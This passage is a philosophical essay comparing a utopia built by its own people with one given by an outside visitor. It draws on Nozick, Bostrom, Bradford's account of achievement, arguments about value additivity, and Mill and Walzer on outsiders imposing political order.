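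Lem took another kind of withdrawal, which he called "encystment", more seriously. He estimated that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty, so science would eventually run out of people to recruit. A civilization facing this shortage might find a new way of gathering knowledge, or it might abandon whole fields of research. It could also choose an outcome between success and failure by building "a world within a world", closed off from nature, where it could go on living and growing, unseen from outside.

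Later in the book Lem explains how this might work. Engineers would build a self-repairing system the size of ten Moons, powered by stars. Its internal processes would include planets, forests, ocean waves and intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants would consist of the same processes as their forests and have no bodies in tanks elsewhere, so Lem thinks they would be right to regard their world as real and material. The designer's main difficulty would be to keep them from suspecting that it is artificial, because they would then feel like prisoners and look for a way out. Some of their philosophers would correctly claim that there is more to reality than their world, and the empiricists would shout them down. After several million years, a dissatisfied generation might build another world inside theirs for its descendants.

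It is hard to say whether such a place would be a built utopia or a given one, because the makers built it but the inhabitants found themselves there. The inhabitants may in some sense be descendants of the makers, but unlike the children of the first planet, they have never heard of the people who did the work, so it would be odd to say they can take pride in it. If the achievements of the dead can belong to the living at all, it probably matters that the living can find out about them.

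### A machine without a plug

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger moved the question from the individual to society by removing the plug. They pointed out that the plug limited the original case to one person's choice about one life and implied that a world outside the machine would continue. In their version, "Experience Machine n.0", large companies gradually connect sensors and automated systems until these cover the Earth and give every human being as much happiness as possible at the lowest social cost. The reader has to decide whether to build it.

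Frischmann and Selinger argued that the cheapest way for a system to make billions of people happy is to lower their expectations. The system might instead produce a world of happy sages, but it would still determine what people wanted. They held that building it would amount to forcing everyone to plug into an experience machine, and they expected even a committed hedonist, someone who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, to hesitate. When they put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, he replied that he saw democracy as a means to an end, and that optimum happiness for all sentient beings for ever would be worth more if it were really possible.

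Despite its name, this differs from Nozick's experience machine because the food and the neighbours are real and nobody need be in a tank. Humans build it, so it could be a built utopia, but the people inside have lost control over it once it is built, along with any say in forming their own desires. Frischmann and Selinger propose instead a world that people can switch off and that leaves them enough freedom to pursue different ideas of a good life. The second planet meets that standard, since the visitor has gone.

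Their account of humanity as an inheritance doesn't count against the second planet either. They cite an 1838 speech in which Abraham Lincoln said that each generation receives its laws and liberties from its ancestors and owes them to its successors. On that view, everyone alive has received most of what they value as a gift, and the important thing is to pass it on in good condition. People on the second planet could do that too, although some of their inheritance came from a visitor rather than their ancestors.

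Frischmann and Selinger also offered a pair of thought experiments. In the first, Jane's life would feel exactly the same on Nozick's machine as off it. A hedonist should be willing to let a coin toss decide between the two, but Frischmann and Selinger suspected that most people would not be. In the second, you learn that you are already on the machine and may leave for an identical real life. They predicted that most people would stay. They explained both answers as a bet in favour of free will, since people will go on believing that the life they have is free. But a preference for the status quo would also produce both answers, so the pair gives little support to the claim about free will.

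Frischmann and Selinger conceded that past generations had shaped people's present resistance to such a machine, and that people could gradually come to accept it. They would not regard majority support as enough to justify building it, because it would deny later generations the freedom to choose. This is a reasonable limit on majority rule, but it protects people's ability to change their world and leaves open whether they need to have made it.

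### Why the result machine is the closer model

None of Nozick's three reasons for refusing the experience machine applies to the second planet. People there set broken legs and run for office, are kind or unkind, and are in contact with reality, including the truth about where their hospitals came from. So a person who would never enter the machine has, so far, no reason to refuse the visitor's gift.

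The result machine is closer because its results are real. We can imagine one that works out what a whole people would achieve in four hundred years and brings it about overnight. The two planets would then have the same achievements, produced by work on the first and by the machine on the second. This also improves on Wald's example, because the recipients get only what they would have managed themselves, so they have less reason to feel outclassed than if the aliens had sent something far beyond human ability.

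Whether we should refuse such a machine depends on what it would give us. A woman who would otherwise spend six years writing a novel might well refuse a machine that could print it tonight, because she wanted to write it. But if she would spend those years finding a vaccine, she clearly ought to accept, because refusing would let people die so that she could be the one who found it. She may still regret not finding it herself, and that regret is the best evidence the example offers that authorship is valuable for its own sake.

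Most of what a utopia contains, such as clean water and peace, is like the vaccine, because people need it soon. Songs and festivals are more like the novel, because much of the point is in making them. A visitor who supplied hospitals but left people to write their own songs would take much less from them than one who supplied both.

The comparison is imperfect because the result machine's output depends on its user. If the woman had less talent, the machine would print a worse novel, but the visitor's laws need not depend on what the people of the second planet would have written. Someone could argue that this dependence makes the machine's results partly hers, as a house is partly the work of an architect who never laid a brick. But the architect thought of the house, while the woman never had the thoughts that would have gone into the novel, which the machine predicted.

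Nozick said that the question was connected with causal accounts of knowledge but didn't explain how. One possible explanation starts from lucky guesses. Someone who guesses the right answer doesn't know it, because the fact didn't lead to the belief in the right way. Similarly, a result can match what someone would have done without being their doing, because it didn't come about through their choices and effort. In the 1989 version, Nozick wrote that we want to respond to reality, alter it and create "new actuality ourselves". He thought that this connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it. This comes close to saying that authorship has final value, though he was writing about individual lives, not about a people.

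Nozick's complaint that the machines live our lives for us depends on how long the machine runs. If a people uses it once, they lose the four hundred years of work that would have led to the result, but what they do afterward is their own. If it stays on, then whenever someone is about to achieve something, the machine has already produced the result. The visitor who leaves is like a machine used once, so the complaint applies much more strongly to a benefactor who stays and keeps helping.

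### Bostrom's solved world

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a permanent version of this in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He described a "solved world" that is well governed and technologically mature, meaning that its control over nature is close to the greatest possible. Machines do everything better and more cheaply than people can. Bostrom mainly asks what would be left for people to do if everything went well, rather than predicting such a world.

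Bostrom distinguished shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to do paid work, from deep redundancy, in which much of what they do in their free time also loses its practical point. People could adjust to shallow redundancy as many retired or wealthy people do, by filling their days with hobbies, exercise and family life. Under deep redundancy, people who exercise to be fit could take a drug instead, and people who study to learn a language could have the knowledge put directly into their brains. Shopping is pointless if a machine can already predict what you will like, and machines might do even some of the work of raising children better than parents. People could also alter their minds to avoid boredom, but Bostrom did not think that the absence of boredom settles whether a life is interesting.

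He then listed five things that could still give such lives value. The simplest is pleasure, which could be far greater than anything people feel now. Next is the quality of experience in a wider sense, such as appreciating beauty or understanding difficult truths. People could also do an activity for its own sake, as when they dance. They could adopt artificial purposes to have something to strive for, as players do in a game. Finally, they could have purposes from their relationships and traditions, such as honouring the dead in person, which a machine can't do on their behalf.

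These last two sources put a limit on what the result machine can do. A runner who wants to finish a marathon on foot gains nothing from a taxi to the finish line. Similarly, a society could decide to write its laws without help from machines simply because it wants them to be its own work.

Critics can reply that such invented purposes are a kind of pretence. That can't be right about all of them, since the existence of cars doesn't make a marathon fake. But even a good game lacks the kind of reason a woman has for carrying water to a thirsty village, which holds whether or not she enjoys the work. In a solved world the village already has water, and restoring her reason would mean making people thirsty, which would be monstrous. Relationships are the best exception. If a child wants her father to read to her, and not a machine with a nicer voice, he has a reason to read that he didn't invent.

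Readers of the book have argued most about whether engineering could eliminate purposelessness. Some hold that purposelessness is only a feeling, so future minds could be engineered to find everything they do purposeful. Others compare this to Nietzsche's "last man", who is content because he has suppressed everything in himself that might object. Defenders reply that experiences with more meaning than we can now conceive would be nothing like the last man's shallow comfort. As with the experience machine, people who think only the feeling of purpose matters should accept the engineering, while those who want their purposes to be real will want more.

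Another objection is that people in such a world would be the pets of machines, as some readers say of the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. This is mainly a worry about whether people would keep control once they lived there. They might keep or lose the power to overrule the machines whether or not they had useful work left to do.

Other readers have said that a lack of purpose is not unique to utopia. Most people today do work that someone else could do, and many comfortable people fill their time with friends, children and small rivalries. This makes the solved world less alien, although it could equally mean that purposelessness is already a problem. But people today are still needed in ways that people in a solved world would not be, as when a nurse stays home and her ward is short-staffed.

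People could become redundant, or reach the end of discovery that Wald feared, in a world they built or in one they were given. The people of the first planet might one day reach a solved world by themselves, while the second planet is not yet solved, because its people still fall ill and its power stations still need repairs. Someone who finds Bostrom's solved world empty therefore has a reason to worry about where progress ends, but no reason yet to prefer the planet that people built.

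## Changing one feature of the gift at a time

A reader might refuse Nozick's tank, feel uneasy about Wald's aliens and hesitate over the visitor to the second planet. Those stories differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference caused each reaction. We can find out by using a series of paired stories, with only one feature changed in each pair. The philosopher James Rachels used such a pair in 1975 to test whether killing is worse than letting die. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) summarizes his cases. A man sets out to drown his innocent cousin. In one version he does it, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. Rachels thought neither version was morally worse, and inferred that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in other cases either.

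Five features of a gift seem most likely to matter: who gives it, what they give, whether the recipients asked for it, whether the giver can take it back and whether the recipients know where it came from. Five kinds of giver, four kinds of gift and three yes-or-no questions make 160 versions of the story, though some are impossible, since chance can't grant a request. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting story takes only ten variations, but these will miss any effect that appears only when two features change together.

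### Who gives, and what

Suppose nobody visited the second planet, and its people were just lucky. A native fruit prevents infections, hot springs heat the houses, and wide oceans keep rival peoples apart. They built no more of their utopia than the people the visitor helped, but, as with the cure found in crystals, there is no giver to resent or suspect, and people rarely regret natural advantages such as good soil. If someone's unease disappears in this version, they were probably reacting to the giver. If it remains, it is better evidence for the value of authorship. The two cases don't match perfectly, because chance can supply natural resources more easily than political institutions.

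If the giver is a god who made all humans, that god also gave the builders of the first planet their hands and minds, so a believer may see both planets as gifts and be grateful for both. If the medicines and treaties instead come from an archive left by a vanished human colony, the settlers do no more work than they would with an alien archive, yet many readers would probably mind the gift less. Their reaction would then depend on whom they count as "we".

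A machine that humans built is harder to classify. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a study of a "sacred" text that a language model produced, raises the objection that any meaning in the text comes from the person who prompted the model, the people whose writings trained it, or its readers. The study doesn't settle the question and claims only that readers can find meaning in the text. A cure that such a machine discovers could likewise be credited to any of them. If the machine learned from two centuries of human medical research, the cure looks more like an inheritance than it would if the machine had started from nothing.

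Humans can also be the givers. Lifeboat Foundation's *What If the Third World is in Outer Space?* (2014) imagines that people from Earth find a species much like themselves, which has mobile phones but lives half as long because it lacks the infrastructure for longer lives. Its members think their lives are fine apart from some internal strife. The essay offers four policies: civilize them whatever the consequences, cultivate them slowly over generations, leave supplies and temporary advisers until they can produce the supplies themselves, or only trade. Readers who distrust the visitor may find it decent for humans to send supplies and advisers, which would suggest that they distrusted the visitor for being alien. But whether to help is a separate question from what the recipients lose by being helped, and someone could send the advisers while regretting that the other species will not achieve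 longer lives on its own.

The kind of gift matters at least as much as the giver. If the visitor leaves finished power stations and no manual, people live comfortably until something breaks, and readers will probably worry about dependence. If it leaves only the manual, people must still train engineers, pour concrete and settle quarrels over land, so after forty years much of what stands is their own work. A constitution falls in between, because it does nothing unless officials and voters keep following it.

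A gift of knowledge can still take away the chance to discover it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, describes a colleague, Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will destroy the opportunities for achievement through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. The essay replies that AI may dull the lazy but may also inspire the ambitious. Both arguments are about what people will be able to do afterwards, and neither depends on who made what they already have.

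The most troubling gift is a change to people's minds. Suppose the visitor makes everyone peaceful instead of leaving treaties, much as the political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a chemical that would change a people's politics. The recipients will approve, but their approval is poor evidence that the gift was good, because the gift produced it. Those who might have objected are also no longer quite the same people.

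### Asking for it, and having to give it back

In the original story nobody invites the visitor, though nobody objects to it. Suppose instead that the settlers debate for ten years, vote, and send a signal asking for help. They now take part in the choice but still do none of the work. Readers who feel much better about this version cared about consent. Others may feel worse about it, because asking for help can seem like begging and hurt people's pride in a way an uninvited gift doesn't.

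Now suppose the visitor leaves but keeps a switch that turns off the power stations. To rule out fear, suppose also that everyone knows for certain it will never use the switch. Some readers will still object to living under someone else's control, even if it is never used. This objection doesn't depend on whether the utopia was built or given, because a people who built their own power stations and then gave a neighbour the switch would be in the same position. The visitor's beneficiaries could also escape that position by learning to rewire the stations.

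### The secret gift and its mirror image

People usually know whether they built their world. In the secret gift, they believe they built a world that they were given, which separates the belief from the fact. Suppose that everyone who saw the visitor has died and a flood has destroyed the records. Historians study the old workshops honestly and conclude that their ancestors built everything over four hundred years. Children learn this at school and are proud of it.

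In the reverse case, the ancestors did spend four hundred years on the work, but a flood destroyed their records too, and honest historians conclude that a visitor brought everything in one night. Nobody lies in either story, so deception doesn't affect the comparison.

Together with the two original planets, this gives four cases, and all four are needed. A reader might prefer the original built planet to the secret gift only because it is bad to be wrong about one's own history. But the people of the mirror image are just as wrong, so error can't explain why a reader would prefer the mirror image to the secret gift. Pride can't explain it either, because the people in the secret gift have more of it. A reader with that preference seems to value the fact that the people built their world themselves.

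The two cases also separate the effects of authorship that depend on what people believe, such as pride and perhaps the care they take of public buildings, from practical skill, which depends more on what they or their teachers did. Someone who holds the effects view should therefore expect the secret gift to bring most of the benefits of pride, at least until a scholar finds evidence of the visitor. If only the belief mattered, the kindest thing would be to help the scholar hide that evidence. Most people would object to doing so, although a general respect for truth could explain why.

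On another view, neither fact nor belief is enough alone. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) discusses theories on which a person's good consists in a whole that combines a subjective state, such as pleasure, with an objective one, such as knowledge, rather than in either alone. Hurka names Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan among their defenders. On a hybrid theory of authorship, the good would lie in having built your world and appreciating that you did. This good would be missing from both the secret gift and its mirror image, but the people of the mirror image could gain it by learning the truth.

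### A worked example with invented scores

The invented scores below illustrate the method. They show how good, out of 100, a reader might judge four societies that differ only in who made them and whether their people are in charge afterwards.

| | People in charge | People not in charge | Cost of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People made it** | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| **Another agent gave it** | 88 | 50 | 38 |
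| **Cost of not having made it** | 2 | 12 | |

A reader who pictures the giver still ruling compares 90, for a society its people built and control, with 50, for one they neither built nor control. Only part of this 40-point gap is the value of building one's own world. Taking control away from the builders lowers the score by 28 points, and changing only the origin lowers it by 2. The other 10 points are lost only when both changes are made together, which statisticians call an interaction.

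There might be an interaction because a people that built a good society and then handed power to a machine has made at least one major decision about its own life, while a people that received its society from a visitor who then stayed to rule has never made any. Someone else might find it more shameful for a people to have brought about its own loss of control, and score the builders at 45 instead of 62. For that reader, having made the society would count against a people that no longer controlled it.

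The split into 28, 2 and 10 also depends on starting from the best society. Starting from the worst, control alone adds 38 points and authorship alone adds 12, which together exceed the 40-point gap by 10. *Comparing apples with oranges*, a philosophical paper on comparing the strength of causes, describes a similar problem in biology. Biologists learn to treat the question of whether genes or environment did more for a single plant's height as meaningless, since without either the plant would have no height. The comparison is easier for the societies, because one with neither authorship nor control still scores 50, so each addition has a definite size. But the share of the 40 points due to authorship still ranges from 2 to 12, depending on the order of the changes.

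The sizes of the gaps between readers' scores also have to be meaningful. If readers are sure only of the order of the four societies, they could equally well score them 100, 88, 62 and 50. Changing the origin then lowers the score by 12 points in both columns, and the interaction disappears. An interaction remains under every such rescaling only if the order of the built and given societies reverses between columns, as it does for the reader who finds the builders' cage more shameful.

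### Why a small difference in one pair proves little

A reader who compares only the two societies whose people are in charge finds a difference of 2 points, dismisses it as noise and concludes that origin doesn't matter. This argument has the same form as Rachels's. The American philosopher Kagan calls such arguments contrast arguments and criticizes them in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to Brown, Kagan objects that they rest on a hidden assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If that were true, origin would make the same difference everywhere. In the invented scores it makes a difference of 2 points in one column and 12 in the other, and the first difference could just as well have been zero.

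Brown gives a clearer case from Kant, who held that it is better that virtuous people are happy and vicious people are unhappy. With invented numbers, a virtuous life might score 10 if happy and 2 if unhappy, and a vicious life −6 if happy and −2 if unhappy. Someone who looked only at vicious people would conclude that happiness makes things worse.

In 1903 the British philosopher G. E. Moore warned against adding up values in this way. He used the name "organic unities" for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. One of Brown's examples is a team of mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists. Moore tested a thing's value by imagining it existing in isolation and asking whether it would be good. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* examines this test and questions the principle of organic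 unities. The test can't be applied to self-authorship, because people can't have made a society unless the society exists, and its people either run it or don't. Brown similarly points out that nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. He thinks the values of such incomplete things have no practical importance, because only wholes ever exist.

Brown also argues that additivity is less demanding than Kagan's critics and allies have supposed. The naive version, in which the value of X and Y together is always the value of X plus the value of Y, counts overlapping parts twice. "X and X" is just X, so X's value would have to be twice itself, which is possible only if everything is worth zero. If additivity applies only to parts that don't overlap, almost any set of scores is additive.

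The four societies show how. Each society rules out the other three, and we can treat each ruling-out as a part with its own value. Suppose ruling out the built society whose people are in charge is worth 6⅔ points, ruling out the given one whose people are in charge 8⅔, ruling out the built one under another's rule 34⅔, and ruling out the given one under another's rule 46⅔. Then the best society, the built one whose people are in charge, is worth 8⅔ + 34⅔ + 46⅔ = 90, and the other three scores also come out right. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz likewise defends the unpopular view that a thing's goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. Someone who holds this view could count "never had a say at any stage" as a separate feature worth −10.

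The reader who stopped at 2 points still made an error. Additivity in Brown's sense fits the scores because it no longer requires a difference in one pair to reappear in another, and he suggests that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for the error. The same warning applies to the other side, because we can infer little about societies that their people control from a gap of 12 between two that their people don't. But an inference that fails as proof may still be reasonable as evidence. If origin made almost no difference across twenty varied pairs, it would be stubborn to insist that origin must matter in the next one.

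The history of a situation can also change how much its other features count. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a puzzling passage in which Parfit calls inequality a bad feature, yet says that it doesn't make an outcome worse when it arises by "mere addition". That happens when extra people with worthwhile lives come to exist alongside better-off people whom they don't affect. Living under another's rule might similarly count as less bad for a people who chose it. Origin would then matter without having a fixed value of its own.

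### What Bradford's account of achievement predicts

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most developed theory of why making something might be good in her book *Achievement* (2015), and restates it in a later paper, *Failure*. On her account, an achievement must be difficult, meaning that it takes the person a lot of effort, and the person must bring about the result competently. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but being flown to the top by helicopter is not. Neither is a hole-in-one when the golfer swings in the wrong direction and a bird drops the ball in the hole. *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) gives the example of a lottery win, which is extremely unlikely and results from buying a ticket, but comes about by luck instead of skill.

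Bradford thinks the value of the product affects how good an achievement is overall, but that every achievement, even a marathon that produces nothing useful, also has a value that doesn't depend on its product. This essential value comes from exercising two basic human capacities, the will in making an effort and reason in acting competently. Exercising both in a single process forms an organic unity, which is worth more than the same effort and reasoning spent on separate tasks. Her account can therefore credit the first planet even for its two failed constitutions, because a difficult and competent attempt counts as an achievement whether or not it succeeds.

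The opposing view here is that only welfare counts, but "welfare" needs a definition. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes "objective list" theories, on which significant achievement is itself part of a person's welfare. Someone who holds such a theory can say that only welfare counts and still prefer the first planet. Bradford (2016) notes that achievement may be part of well-being, although people also sacrifice well-being for it. The sharper contrast is with the view that welfare depends only on how lives feel.

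| Case | Bradford's account | Only how lives feel matters |
|---|---|---|
| Open gift from chance, aliens or a god | Getting it is no achievement for the recipients | No loss, unless knowing about it makes people unhappy |
| Gift from earlier humans | An achievement, but only of those humans | The same |
| Cure found by a machine that humans built | Building the machine is an achievement; finding the cure may not be | No loss |
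| Knowledge without goods | Putting it to hard use is an achievement | Depends on whether people enjoy the work |
| Altered minds | No achievement, and fewer later if effort becomes unnecessary | A gain if people are happier |
| Gift that people asked for | No achievement, unless winning the help was hard | Matters only through relief or shame |
| Gift that the giver can withdraw | Makes no difference | Worse only if people are afraid |
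| Secret gift | No achievement, whatever people believe | As good as having built it |
| Mirror image | A real achievement by the ancestors | As bad as knowing it was a gift |

The secret gift and its mirror image produce the clearest disagreement. Bradford says achievement is one of the main reasons people reject the experience machine. The secret gift extends that test to a whole society whose hospitals are real.

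On Bradford's account of achievement, the mirror-image case depends on whether the people who did the work understood what they were doing. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains that she defines competence, roughly, as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the result. If the ancestors knew what they were doing and only their descendants forgot, the achievement stands. But if the ancestors dug ditches as a religious ritual, drained the marshes by accident and thanked a spirit for the dry land, then by Bradford's definition draining the marshes wasn't their achievement.

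Competence also matters when a machine finds a cure. Epoché Magazine's *How to drive a car* quotes Bradford's requirement that people have "the right sort of understanding about the final product". Engineers may understand well how they trained a machine but have little idea how it arrived at a cure. Von Kriegstein reports that Bradford gives more weight to beliefs that cover more of the causal chain, so the engineers' claim to the cure would grow with their understanding of how it works. This at least partly answers whether humanity makes or receives such a cure, and the answer could differ from one cure to the next.

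Because her account makes difficulty relative to the agent, it has the strange implication that transforming the second planet was no achievement for the visitor if it took little effort. An all-powerful god could not achieve anything either, since nothing would be difficult for it. The founding of the given utopia would then be no one's achievement. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that an account based on difficulty focuses too narrowly on the will, and that an activity can be an achievement if it fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. On that view, citizens of the second planet who run its courts wisely are achieving something even if they find the work easy.

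Bradford's account concerns agents, and it is unclear whether a people is an agent. No single person competently caused the first planet's utopia, since each physician or striker understood only a small part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a view on which people who act together form a group that literally has intentions, and reports that the philosopher John Searle rejected it. Even defenders of this view might doubt that it applies to a group whose members lived centuries apart. If there is no collective agent, the first planet has many individual achievements, and "we built this" is shorthand for them. Such a people would at least not need a plan, because Bradford thinks discoveries and inventions can be achievements even when nobody aimed at them.

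### The world that everyone inherits

The most serious objection to the value of self-authorship is that everyone born on the first planet after the last treaty inherited a good society without effort, just as people on the second planet did. In Bradford's terms, their world is a windfall. If self-authorship is supposed to make people's lives better, it seems to have stopped doing so when the last founder died, and the planets now differ only in a history that benefits nobody alive.

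A defender can reply that the citizens belong to a people that has outlived its earlier members, as an orchestra can. The living say "we" about what their people did before they were born, honour treaties their great-grandparents signed, and pay interest on old loans. So only citizens of the first planet can truthfully say that their people made their world.

How much the reply achieves depends on what passes from a group to its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a parallel dispute over whether it is appropriate to hold individual members responsible for harm that other members or the group itself caused. If blame can't pass to descendants, it is hard to see why credit should. Debts are a poor guide, because a woman can owe money that her dead father borrowed without deserving criticism for borrowing it. Most likely, the people as a whole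 keeps the achievement and its living members gain something more modest, such as a reason to feel connected to it. Someone who thinks that only individuals' lives matter will say that this connection has value only if it improves those lives.

People with no ancestral connection to the builders can also become members. Suppose a family moves from the second planet to the first and gains citizenship there. Most people would let them say "our constitution" within a few years. If joining is enough to give someone a share in an achievement, a share is easy to get, and if it isn't, many citizens of ordinary countries have less of a share in their country's achievements than they think.

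Another reply is that each generation keeps making its world by repairing and amending what it received. This is true, and it gives the living something of their own to be proud of, but it is equally true of the second planet. After two hundred years its people will have rebuilt most of the power stations and rewritten many of the laws, so the difference in origin would shrink with every decade, although the first planet would always have had the harder start.

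The reply from membership also makes it uncertain what counts as a gift. Suppose that engineers and lawyers from Earth, rather than an alien visitor, had transformed the second planet. A settler who regards humanity as her people could say that her people did this themselves, while a neighbour who regards only the planet's settlers as his people would say that foreigners did it for them.

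## Gifts of political order from one people to another

A settler who regards engineers and lawyers from Earth as foreigners has reason to ask whether a people loses anything when outsiders give it a better government. Political philosophers have long argued about this, but their examples come mostly from war and colonial rule, where the outsiders bring soldiers and often stay. These examples therefore need as much analysis as the stories about machines and aliens.

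### Mill on freedom that lasts

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a free country should generally not help another people overthrow its own rulers. If people do not love liberty enough to win it from domestic oppressors, he argued, the liberty that others bestow on them will have "nothing real, nothing permanent". He thought a general or a group of conspirators would soon abolish the new institutions or keep them as empty forms. He made an exception when a foreign power was propping up the oppressor. After the Hungarians had shown that they were likely to defeat Austria, Russia helped Austria crush them, and Mill thought it would have been honourable for England to threaten to take Hungary's side.

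Mill thinks the struggle for freedom tests whether people value freedom enough to defend it, and also teaches them to value it, because they grow attached to what they have fought for. If the struggle were only a test, a people who would have fought for freedom could be given it and keep it just as well. If it also teaches, a people given freedom miss the lesson, unless they can learn it in some other way, such as by running their own towns and courts. Mill's evidence doesn't settle whether the struggle is only a test or also teaches. He says that no people ever stayed free unless it was determined to, but people can be determined to keep something they didn't fight for.

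Either way, Mill was making a prediction, and he hedged it. He said that such help could "seldom" be right, and he admitted that peoples who had freed themselves often lost their freedom too. Japan after 1945 is the usual counterexample. The second planet is another by stipulation, since its elections are still free after fifty years, so his prediction gives no reason to object to the visitor's gift. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he objected to lasting rule by a good despot, because he thought that people with no part in managing their own affairs would become passive. But that is also a claim about effects, and it applies to a ruler who stays.

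Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, limited his rule to "civilized" nations. He wrote that "barbarians" had no rights as a nation, except to treatment that would fit them to become one as soon as possible. This is offensive and fits badly with his argument. If foreign officials could prepare Indians for freedom, struggle is not the only way to prepare for it, and it is unclear why foreigners could not have prepared Hungarians too.

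### Walzer and his four critics

Michael Walzer drew on Mill to argue in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that armies should normally stay out of other people's countries, even badly governed ones. Four reviewers, Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban, objected that he had put the rights of states above the rights of the people living in them. Walzer replied in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) that foreigners know too little about a people's history and loyalties to judge its government, and must presume some "fit" between people and government. Citizens may rebel against a tyrant, but they may also decide not to, and an invading army takes that decision away from them. He allowed exceptions when a nation is fighting to leave an empire, when another foreign power has already intervened in a civil war, and when a government massacres, enslaves or expels its people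 in very large numbers.

Wasserstrom asked what else a people could lose from an attack aimed only at a government that already denies them their rights. Walzer answered with the example of the Nicaraguan revolution. The Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign in 1978. To win in 1979, they had to bring in new allies, and in return they made fairly explicit commitments about the government they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, as Luban thought one should have, the bargaining would have stopped, and the foreigners and their favourite faction would have decided what came next. This is a good reason to value the process, but part of that value comes from its effects, since commitments to allies can restrain a new government.

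Walzer then described a bloodless intervention. Revolutionaries in an imaginary Algeria promise a secular democracy but create a brutal military and religious dictatorship that subordinates women. Nobody has tested its popularity in an election, but it has deep roots in the country's history and religion. Sweden has a chemical that, added to their water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. It would erase their political and religious culture, leave them with no sense of loss, and give them the knowledge and will to create a government that respects their rights. Walzer assumed that his readers would much prefer the Swedish system, as he did, but he was certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. He argued that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for them, even though individual Algerians never chose them from a range of alternatives, and that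 an outsider's valuation can't override that. He accepted the apparent paradox that a people can have a right to a state that violates their rights.

One of his reasons is that this is the only kind of state the Algerians are likely to call their own, but that would stop being true once they drank the water. They would then call the new state their own just as sincerely, and they would have built it themselves, since the chemical supplies only the ability and the wish to build it. The visitor to the second planet instead supplied the institutions and left people's wishes alone.

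Several things are wrong in Walzer's story at once, and different versions of it separate them.

| Version | Minds changed by a drug | Secret | Old culture lost | Outsiders responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Swedes drug the water | Yes | Presumably | Yes | Yes |
| They announce it first, but there is no other water | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every Algerian votes for it first | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
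| Algeria's own rulers do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Swedish textbook persuades everyone | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| The Swedes replace the government overnight and go home | No | No | Not at once | Yes |

Announcing the plan would hardly improve it, so secrecy is at most a small part of the wrong. It would be at least as bad if Algeria's own rulers drugged the water, so the wrong doesn't depend on foreigners doing it. The textbook might end the old religion and politics as completely as the chemical would, and its ideas would be just as Swedish, yet few people would say that the Swedes may not publish it or send advisers whom the Algerians can ignore. Walzer himself says that anyone may make arguments to another people, and he doesn't rule out every use of diplomatic or economic pressure. So most of the objection to the chemical is that it changes people's minds without giving them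 reasons.

The vote is harder to judge. If everyone really wants the change, the case resembles a patient choosing a treatment that will alter his personality, which many people would allow. If only 60 per cent want it, the Swedes would be drugging the other 40 per cent against their will.

The chemical is poor evidence for the value of collective self-authorship. Almost everyone would reject it even if self-authorship were worthless, because people have a right not to have strangers rewrite their beliefs. Walzer's critics could reject it for the same reason and still support an invasion that freed people from a tyrant without altering their beliefs.

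The overnight change of government is the closest match to the second planet. Walzer would object to it, since he says his arguments rule out outsiders determining a country's constitution, with or without force. But many people in his Algeria presumably support the old regime, while nobody on the second planet objected to the visitor. Walzer says it would be odd to accuse invaders of any crime if a clear majority welcomes them, though he thinks this almost never happens outside his three exceptions. So his theory gives no clear reason to think the visitor did wrong. It does give a reason to think the second planet missed something, because he says a people's political process has value even when it is ugly and its outcome is unjust.

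Three of the critics published rejoinders the same year. In one, *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban argued that the unified nation-state is a myth that covers up class conflict, violence and repression. This is a serious problem for the Algerian case, because the women whom the regime subordinates are also Algerians, and calling its politics "values for the Algerian people" counts their husbands' and rulers' values as theirs. The same doubt applies to the first planet, where workers had to strike for shorter hours. For the employers who opposed them, those hours are something other people made.

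Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, identified collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's view. He now thought his earlier label for that view, "the morality of states", had obscured how much it differed from the traditional picture of a society of states. He also found Walzer's remarks on "fit" ambiguous. In one place fit is what outsiders must presume, in another it is the standard of legitimacy, and in a third even an illegitimate state can have it. If fit is a matter of people's habits and loyalties, as the third use suggests, a constitution from outside could acquire it within a generation or two.

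### Foreign rulers who govern well

Most colonial rule was cruel, and its cruelty is enough to condemn it. But if cruelty were its only wrong, a colonial power that governed well would have done nothing wrong. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) uses the possibility of such a power to test three explanations of why colonies had a claim to independence.

According to the instrumentalist explanation, colonial governments lost their right to rule by failing to protect basic human rights. Stilz thinks this treats people only as "takers", who benefit from institutions, and ignores their interest in being "makers" of them. In 1919 the League of Nations set up a mandate system meant to make colonial powers govern for the good of their subjects. Stilz argues that even if the powers had done so, their subjects could still have objected to being ruled by foreigners. She admits that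 a committed instrumentalist would deny this.

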